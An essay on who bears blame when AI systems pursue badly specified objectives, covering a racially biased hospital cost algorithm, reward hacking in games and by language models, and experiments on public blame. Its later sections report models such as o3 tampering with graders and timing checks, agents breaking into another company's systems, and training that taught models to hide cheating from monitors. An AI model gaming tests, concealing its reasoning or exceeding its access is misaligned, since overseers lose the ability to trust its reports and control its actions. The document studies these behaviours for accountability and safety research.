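# Who is blamed when an AI system pursues a badly specified objective

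## What a badly specified objective is and who could answer for it

An AI system's objective is the measurable quantity that its developers build or train it to increase, such as points in a game or the accuracy of a forecast. Developers usually want something harder to measure, such as healthy patients or well-chosen employees, so they use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that tends to rise and fall with what they want. An objective is misspecified when a system can meet it without achieving the purpose behind it. Such a system can harm people while doing exactly what its developers asked for, and it is hard to say who is at fault because nothing malfunctioned and often nobody wanted the result. Engineers, courts, armed forces, legislators and the public have all had to assign responsibility for this kind of harm, and they have done so in different ways.

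Misspecification is a normal hazard of machine learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following hand-written rules. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, trace the hazard to the mathematical expression that someone must write for the training process to optimise, which for any complicated task is a simplification. Some of the resulting failures are obvious in the laboratory, as when a trained agent earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend (reward hacking). Rudner and Toner worry more about failures that no test catches and that appear only after long use or at large scale. Amazon, for instance, trained a résumé-screening tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, and its engineers discovered only after several months that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing words like "women's".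 Researchers could study the mechanism in more detail in an algorithm used across US hospitals, because they were able to examine its inputs and its objective as well as its results.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to rank patients by expected need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. Industry estimates suggest that similar tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used 2013 to 2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital.

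The software used a year of insurance claims: diagnoses, procedures, medications, past costs, age, sex and type of insurance. It did not use race. The risk score it computed was a prediction of the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

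The score worked as a forecast of spending. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, averaging $35,541 and $34,059 respectively in the top 5% of scores. But the score failed as a guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

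Statisticians would describe the contrast in terms of calibration. Write R for the risk score and Y for some outcome. The score is calibrated across the two groups if, at any given score, the expected outcome is the same for both:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The equation roughly held when Y was next year's costs, but the left side was larger when Y was the number of chronic illnesses. This is because Black patients received less care. For the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient generated on average $1,801 less in spending per year than a White patient. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers consider other explanations, including transport, the competing demands of work and childcare, Black patients' distrust of the health system and doctors' bias. Whatever the causes, any accurate forecast of spending would understate how ill Black patients were.

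To test how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. Among the patients each one ranked at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The top group under the chronic-conditions predictor accounted for less of all spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5% under the total-cost predictor. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but those figures come from a simulation. In it, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result gauges the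 size of the gap in health, and none of the trained predictors came close to the 46.5% share.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were planning to include the improvement in a future round of development.

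Within days, on 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the product, Impact Pro, to hospitals. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their view that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

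### Working as designed

UnitedHealth's answer was correct but didn't address the regulators' complaint. Engineers verify a product by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether a product that meets that specification serves the need. The cost model passed verification but failed validation as a way of choosing who needed extra care.

A malfunction shows up in verification. If a coding error had dropped some patients' claims, the score would have predicted costs less accurately, and correcting the error would have fixed the problem. A misspecified objective can't be fixed this way. A better cost forecast would have reproduced the gap in spending more faithfully, and the gap in care along with it. Anyone who investigates such a case by looking for a component that departed from the design will not find one. Product liability lawyers use a related concept,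 the design defect, which is a fault in the plan itself that makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when the factory builds it exactly as intended.

Whether an objective is misspecified depends on what its purpose was, and people can disagree about that. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The algorithm suited a hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients. But its stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Evidence also suggests that care management programmes do not lower costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even a hospital that wanted to save money might have done better to predict avoidable costs.

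The word "objective" is itself ambiguous. People use it for the purpose the designers had in mind, the quantity they wrote down, and the goal the finished system actually pursues. Rudner and Toner call the purpose the ideal specification and the written quantity the design specification. Their third term, the revealed specification, refers to how the system behaves in use. Behaviour is evidence of the goal a system has learned but is not the same as that goal, since two systems with different goals can behave alike until circumstances change.

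In the hospital case, the purpose was to find the patients who most needed help, but the written objective was to forecast spending accurately, which the trained model did. A less accurate model could even have served patients better, if its errors happened to favour sick patients with low bills. Whoever chose the written objective is responsible for that mismatch. A model can also pursue the wrong goal when the written objective is sound. Suppose a hospital had trained a model to predict illness itself, and the sickest patients in its records had nearly always passed through one particular clinic. The model might learn to look for visits to that clinic, and so do well in training but badly at a hospital without such a clinic. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Nobody wrote down the goal the model learned, so its source is the training data, and responsibility lies with whoever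 decided that the testing was sufficient.

### The candidates for blame

Several parties were involved in the hospital case. The specifier is the person or team that chose the objective, here whoever at the manufacturer chose cost. The hospital was the deployer, which put the system to use and tied places in the programme to its scores. The operator is the person using or supervising the system when the harm occurs, here the primary care doctor who received a prompt and decided whether to act on it. Specifiers and operators work inside organisations, whose contracts and incentives shape what they do. UnitedHealth sold a product into a market where insurers were shifting the financial risk of care onto hospitals, so a forecast of cost had obvious appeal. The system itself is the remaining candidate for blame.

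*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) rules out holding the AI system itself responsible for most purposes. The system is not a legal person, so it cannot have legal duties or liability. On the standard view in philosophy, it is not a moral agent either, because it lacks consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act for its own reasons. Philosophers differ over which of these matters, and a few writers reject the standard view. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and carry out tasks, but they warn that talk of transferring moral responsibility to it gives people and institutions a way to avoid their own.

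Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. Porter and colleagues borrow a test for it from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For a very sick Black patient who missed a place in the programme, the set would include the choice of cost as the target, the hospital's threshold, a doctor who let the ranking stand, and the unequal access to care that had kept the patient's past spending low. If any one of these were removed, the rest might not be enough, so all of them are causes, even unequal access to care, which is a social condition and cannot be sued. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a precondition for everything that follows, but it applies too widely to single anyone out for blame.

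Blameworthiness, or deserving blame, also requires control and knowledge. The control condition is that the person acted voluntarily and without undue pressure. The knowledge condition is that the person did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues add that the person must also have fallen short of a duty, or of a standard that others could reasonably expect, before anyone holds them to account. When a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

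The specifier in the hospital case plainly had control, but it is less clear whether it had the relevant knowledge. The manufacturer does not seem to have known about the disparity, and the usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed it. Yet scholars had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so a developer who considered race and cost could have foreseen the problem.

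Blaming the doctors raises a similar difficulty, and they had less power. They could enrol individual patients, and they saw information from those patients' records. Their choices slightly raised the share of Black patients in the programme, to 19.2% from the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. Blaming the doctors for the difference would mean expecting each of them to notice, one patient at a time, a pattern that a research team needed about 100,000 patient-years of data to establish.

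Publication changed all of these judgements. A company or hospital that kept ranking patients by cost alone after October 2019 would have struggled to claim ignorance.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, to stop doing something or to undergo punishment, and someone can be liable without being blameworthy. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The New York regulators similarly treated the developer's intentions as irrelevant.

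### Degrees of fault

Legal rules differ in how much fault they require. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, which Porter and colleagues describe as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence is the usual basis for civil claims for compensation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm. Strict liability, which appears in product liability law and in many regulatory offences, does not depend on fault. The table lists the levels from most to least culpable, with invented variations on the hospital case. Exact definitions differ between legal systems.

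| Level | What it involves | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Aiming at the harm | A developer picks cost as the target in order to keep Black patients out of the programme. |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm without aiming at it | A developer has seen figures showing that Black patients will lose places, and releases the product because it sells. |
| Recklessness | Consciously running an unjustified risk | A developer hears that spending may differ by race and releases the product without checking. |
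| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | A developer never thinks to compare the scores with patients' actual health. |
| Strict liability | Causing the harm, with or without fault | A manufacturer that ran every sensible check must still compensate the patients whom its defective product injured. |

On the published facts, the real manufacturer's conduct before the study looks like negligence at most, and even that is debatable because the company was doing what its whole industry did.

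The level of fault a rule requires can decide a case almost by itself, as recent changes in US civil rights law show. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids hospitals and insurers to discriminate through the tools they use to support care decisions. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the listed characteristics, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from using them.

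The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces these provisions. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from HHS's civil rights office to the health sector, explains that the office regulates the use of such tools, while other agencies regulate the tools themselves. The duty therefore falls on the deployer, not the specifier who chose the target. The focus on inputs also fits the cost algorithm badly. The algorithm used age and sex, which would bring it within the duty, but a hospital checking its inputs for signs of racial bias would have found none, because the bias entered through the target. Another of the letter's suggestions, reading research published in medical journals, would have been more likely to alert a hospital to the problem.

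HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the 2024 rule remains in force, except for its provisions on gender identity, which a federal court vacated in October 2025. The larger change came under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which had applied to practices with discriminatory effects regardless of intent. The department will now act only against intentional discrimination, though it will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* points out that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so the change leaves them effectively without recourse for it under that law. The change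 does not amend Section 1557, and how the department will treat a race-neutral proxy under that section is unsettled. But under the department's Title VI rules, a hospital that ranks patients by cost without intending to disadvantage anyone now commits no violation, however large the resulting gap in care.

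## Engineers and the agents that collected the wrong reward

Three years before New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, engineers at OpenAI watched a program meet a badly chosen objective in a video game, and they treated the mistake as their own. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game from the company's benchmark for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) tries things out, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. The reward was the game's score. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

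The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

OpenAI called this a misspecified reward function. The company chose the objective by using the game's score as a proxy, even though it had not written the scoring rules. Most people who play a racing game try to finish the race regardless of points, so the mismatch between scoring well and finishing the race was unlikely to become apparent until an agent played only for points.

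*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, collects around 60 cases of this kind. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. The arm flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top, which was easier than lifting it onto the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification and find no flaw in the learning algorithm, which worked correctly by finding an easy way to get a high reward. A fuller specification would also have required the red block to be the right way up and squarely on the blue one.

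Nobody in these early discussions seriously proposed blaming the agent. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, later explained why in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It pointed out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to go, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, does list "AI" as the main cause of the boat's behaviour and marks the intent as unintentional, but that entry records causal responsibility, not blame.

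### Objectives that leave something out

The person who wrote the reward is easy to blame when the missing condition is obvious in hindsight, as with the Lego block. Other cases in DeepMind's collection are less clear. A simulated robot being trained to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting an error in the simulator's physics. A simulated hand was trained on the judgements of human evaluators because "grasp the ball" is hard to write as a formula. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it were holding the ball. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the faulty assumptions behind such failures often concern details the designer never thought of, and they expect more such assumptions as tasks grow more complex.

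*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues more generally that AI researchers should see misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not merely the result of poor engineering, just as economists have long accepted that a contract cannot provide for every circumstance. If that is right, a careful engineer could still leave something important out of a reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what such an omission costs. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the AI system's objective mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Their example is a system that chooses what users see online. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the true value is the sum:

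U = A + B + C + D

Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents with a constraint:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise only A + B. Suppose that the feed starts out diverse and good for the community but earns little, and that no attribute can fall below zero. One path the system could take looks like this:

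| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of this path the proxy works, and true value rises with it. True value then falls while the proxy keeps rising, and the users end up worse off than at the start. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because the system would always increase the two in the objective by taking resources from the two left out.

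The loss in the table is modest because C and D can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level. Their proof assumes that the person wants more of every attribute and that resources are scarce, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which happens, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there already is. Finally, the system must optimise its proxy as far as possible while the proxy stays fixed. Much software doesn't meet these conditions. A hospital score that ranks patients once doesn't push anything to its limit, although a recommendation system that runs for years might come closer.

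### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer who cannot write a complete objective might still hope to find a safe incomplete one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

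J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

Their illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the robot may make the worse choice.

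Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. Under the reward for attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the reward ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can freely vary how often it does each thing, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and so leave out nothing that matters, and those that rate every policy the same, which give the system no goal. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't avoid the problem.

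The result changes if the system must choose from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by requiring that the policies differ in more than one dimension, as measured by how often each performs each action in each situation. But the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which a designer does not have.

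It is easy to read too much into these theorems, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training process would ever find either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and acknowledge that engineers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it leaves people worse off than some reference policy would, such as the one already in use. That comparison seems closer to what an injured person would want to know.

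### From the omission to the precautions

If every practical objective leaves something out, engineers cannot be blamed merely for omitting something, because blame requires control and nobody could have written a complete objective. But a particular omission can still be careless. The researchers who rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, for example, could have listed the missing conditions in a few minutes.

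Most of the blame, though, should move to what people do after writing the objective, and both sets of theorems point to precautions they can still take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves unchanged the attributes its objective doesn't mention, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, though they admit it is hard to make a system protect a long and unknown list of things. They also consider a person who checks at regular intervals and either revises the objective or switches the system off. In the worst case, where the system may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the system isn't that wasteful, a person who keeps revising the objective to target whatever matters most at the moment can secure steady improvement, provided the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Skalse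 and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies open to a system or how hard it optimises. They would use learned rewards only to train a system in a controlled setting, and then validate the result before deployment.

By this standard, OpenAI's engineers did fairly well. They picked a bad proxy, but they ran it in a video game and watched what happened. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer apparently never compared its scores with patients' health. This standard also spreads the blame, because the people best placed to watch a system or stop it often work for the deployer.

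### Models that can describe what the user wanted

Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and can usually explain what a task is for. With them, it is no longer safe to assume, as the discussion so far has, that the agent cannot know what its designers meant.

METR tested o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, on programming and AI research tasks. It had already tried the tasks on people and other AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear and the scoring was hard to cheat. One task asked for a fast piece of code to run on a graphics chip. The program that o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the true running time. On another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always gave full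 marks.

Such behaviour occurred in 0.7% of runs on one set of METR's tasks and was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR asked o3 ten times, after it had planned to take the precomputed answer, whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

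METR then took a task on which o3 often cheated and tried telling it not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned a hack in 80% of its first responses. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and was 70% when the prompt described the work as a contribution to Alzheimer's research. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences between these figures may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although it paid people for high scores.

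Rogero lists similar cases from 2026. METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. The coding company Cursor had another model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard programming test, and the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. Simple misspecification also still happens. Several versions of ChatGPT became preoccupied with goblins because a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned them. The mistake there was clearly in the reward, regardless of what the model understood.

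### What training teaches besides the exploit

Developers' training choices affect more than whether a model cheats. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to cheat during training. As Rogero summarises it, learning to cheat made them far more likely to do other things nobody had trained them to do, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

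Changing the instructions worked better. During training, Anthropic told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model could still exploit the tests, but it was now following instructions when it did, and its other misconduct became less common. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why this works, that later work found gaps in the protection, and that Anthropic itself recommends combining it with other safeguards. The result still matters for assigning fault, because similar exploits in training led to different behaviour later, depending on whether the developer had presented them as forbidden or allowed. A developer who leaves a loophole in a test therefore also makes a choice, perhaps without noticing, that affects what the model will learn from using it.

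Penalising the behaviour can also go wrong. Models like o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, and METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor would miss. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly the same. The penalty was itself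 a misspecified objective, because its designers wanted less cheating and the model could satisfy it by writing about cheating less.

### Designer error or model cheating

METR's findings gave engineers a reason to reconsider the old verdict. The boat agent lacked the knowledge that blame requires, but o3 could recognise that its plan went against the user's wishes. It could instead have submitted slower code that did the job or reported that it was stuck. An employee who did the same as o3 after being told directly not to cheat would expect to be blamed, even if the test was flawed.

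Researchers increasingly investigate such behaviour as they might investigate a person's. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic distinguishes a model that misses a harm from one that recognises it and acts anyway, because the two need different safeguards. To tell them apart, its researchers look at what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and whether its behaviour changed when they altered the situation slightly. Courts use similar evidence to decide whether a defendant acted knowingly.

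However, the evidence that models know their exploits are unwanted is weaker than it looks. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits did match what the user wanted. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. METR suggests that a model might treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. A correct answer given afterwards shows that the model can classify its action, but not that it weighed that judgement before acting. Anthropic is cautious even about the reasoning a model writes beforehand, since it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

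The main argument against blaming the model is that developers chose the training that made it behave this way. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a model that cheats successfully in training becomes more inclined to cheat. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, that tested what o3 does when what users want conflicts with what the grading program rewards. The model favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Ward (2026) takes this side in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, discussing an experiment by Palisade Research in which o3 was told to win against a chess program that it could not beat. The model tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. Ward argues that nothing had malfunctioned, because the models pursued the objective they were given.

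That description suits the chess experiment better than METR's. When the prompt includes "Please do not cheat", cheating does not satisfy the objective the model was given. METR also points out that the models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, so whatever drives the behaviour must come from earlier training. This is still designer error, but the designer at fault is then the company that rewarded the model for passing tests it could cheat on, rather than whoever wrote the task where the cheating was found.

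We hold adults responsible for what they do even though upbringing shapes them, but a developer has far more control over which of a model's behaviours get repeated than parents have over a child's. Blaming adults is also useful because they can make amends and may change their ways. A model has nothing with which to compensate anyone, and Google's training run shows that a penalty can hide misconduct without reducing it. METR prefers to repair the flaw in the scoring function whenever a monitor finds a hack, and to leave the model unpunished. Under this approach, the cheating still counts as real, but the developer is responsible for the repair.

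I think this is the better view of the evidence so far.

 

Calling the behaviour cheating helps engineers choose a safeguard, but it takes little responsibility away from developers. In one respect it adds to their responsibility, because a model that can recognise an exploit makes exploits easier for its developer to find. METR built a classifier to look for cheating in o3's written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 queries that METR had made to the model. METR's staff read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified plans to cheat. From mid-2025, then, a company training models on automatically scored tasks had a public warning and a workable way to check for cheating, which is more than the hospital algorithm's manufacturer had when it chose to predict cost.

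## Experiments on whom the public blames

Engineers who catch a system exploiting its objective usually look for the person who wrote the objective or left the loophole open. Psychologists have tested whether other people react the same way. They give volunteers a vignette, a short invented story in which an AI system causes harm, and ask how much blame each party deserves. They change a detail for some volunteers to see what raises or lowers the blame.

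Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story that comes close to a misspecified objective. Henry Brown asks a popular AI assistant to "generate money quickly", without mentioning hacking or any other crime. The AI considers several options, chooses to break into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and causes millions of dollars in losses. It does what Brown asked, but by a method he wouldn't have thought to rule out. Brown both uses the AI and specifies its objective.

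Fifty people from the UK and the US read this story and rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they blamed the AI more than Brown (78.4 against 45). They also thought that the AI had done more to cause the loss (80.4 against 42.2) and was better able to foresee it (67.9 against 38.1). OpenAI's engineers had blamed the reward when their boat went round in circles, but these participants mostly blamed the system that met the request. The standard deviation of Brown's blame score was about 35 points, so some participants must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

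### How much the user asked for

Carro and Lagnado then gave each of about 160 new participants one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown told the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, so he chose both the goal and the means. The second repeated the original request. In the third, Brown made no request but told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence.

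When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he set only the goal, they rated his blame at 49.7 and the AI's at 73.7. The AI broke into the same accounts in both versions, so its closeness to the harm can't explain the change. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following detailed orders as lacking autonomy, and so assign responsibility to whoever directed it.

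The version in which Brown asked for nothing produced almost the same scores as the vague request, 49.4 for him and 73.2 for the AI. Participants apparently blamed him no more for writing a bad objective than for having a conversation that happened to prompt the AI to act. They also did not blame the AI more when it had chosen its own goal; their blame depended on who had chosen the crime.

To test whether people are simply harsher on machines, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles for another 160 participants, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he decided to rob the bank, he scored 93.9 for blame and the AI 25.9. In the original story, the AI had scored 73.7 for making the same decision, and Brown had scored 49.7 for giving the same vague instruction. Participants therefore blamed a human at least 20 points more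 than an AI in the same role. When the AI specifically ordered the hacking and Brown obeyed, he still scored 87.1 and the AI 57.3. Participants may have assumed that an AI, unlike a human, can't refuse orders.

### Adding a developer, or taking the AI apart

None of these stories mentioned the AI's developer. Carro and Lagnado added one in their fourth experiment, again with about 160 people. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not tested the AI's security properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

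A fifth experiment left the developer out and described the AI as two components. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. The table shows the average blame in each version, with the earlier results for comparison.

| Story | Brown's request | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and the AI only | Make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in story |
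| Brown and the AI only | Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in story |
| Developer ignored a test result | Make money by hacking | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Developer skipped proper testing | Make money | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| AI in two parts | Make money by hacking | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | not in story |
| AI in two parts | Make money | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | not in story |

After the vague request, participants blamed the developer most, and much more than the AI. They also blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a warning and for never looking for one. In law, ignoring the warning would be at least reckless, while failing to look might only be negligent.

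When the story included a developer, blame for Brown's vague request fell from 49.7 to 36.4, while blame for the AI did not change reliably. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects judgements of the other humans but not of the machine. The evidence for this is weak because they compared groups recruited for two different experiments, and the developer was not the only difference between the stories. Only the earlier story had Brown explain in court that he wanted to fund a campaign. In the first experiment, which lacked that detail, Brown scored 45, and the difference between 45 and 36.4 could easily be chance in groups of this size. On the other hand, Brown's shopping trip gave people another reason to blame him, and his score still did not rise.

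The drop to 28.2 when the AI had two parts is harder to dismiss, because Brown had done exactly the same thing and the only added details were about how AI agents work. A lawyer or a company spokesman could shift blame away from a user just by describing the system's components.

In these stories the developer either ignored its test results or failed to test properly, and participants weren't told what the developer had trained the AI to do. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a manufacturer that chose to predict cost instead of illness. But it suggests that the public, like the engineers, expects developers to look for dangerous behaviour before releasing a system.

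### Objections to blaming a machine at all

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked about harms more like the hospital algorithm's. Across three studies, 1,153 people in the US read about a person named Taylor. In the first study, an AI system rejected Taylor's job application. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classed Taylor, an emergency patient, as non-urgent, although the symptoms suggested a heart attack or, in some versions, kidney failure. After eight hours, Taylor either saw a doctor or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the deployer each deserved, on scales from 0 to 6.

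Some versions included the system's reason for its decision. An innocent reason, such as Taylor's lack of experience, made no difference overall to how much anyone was blamed. When the reason was Taylor's sex or race, blame rose most for the developer, less for the deployer, and barely changed for the AI. Taylor's death raised blame most for the hospital. Lima and colleagues think people may assign blame according to control, since a developer has more say over how a system reaches decisions, and a hospital has more say over how much harm those decisions can do.

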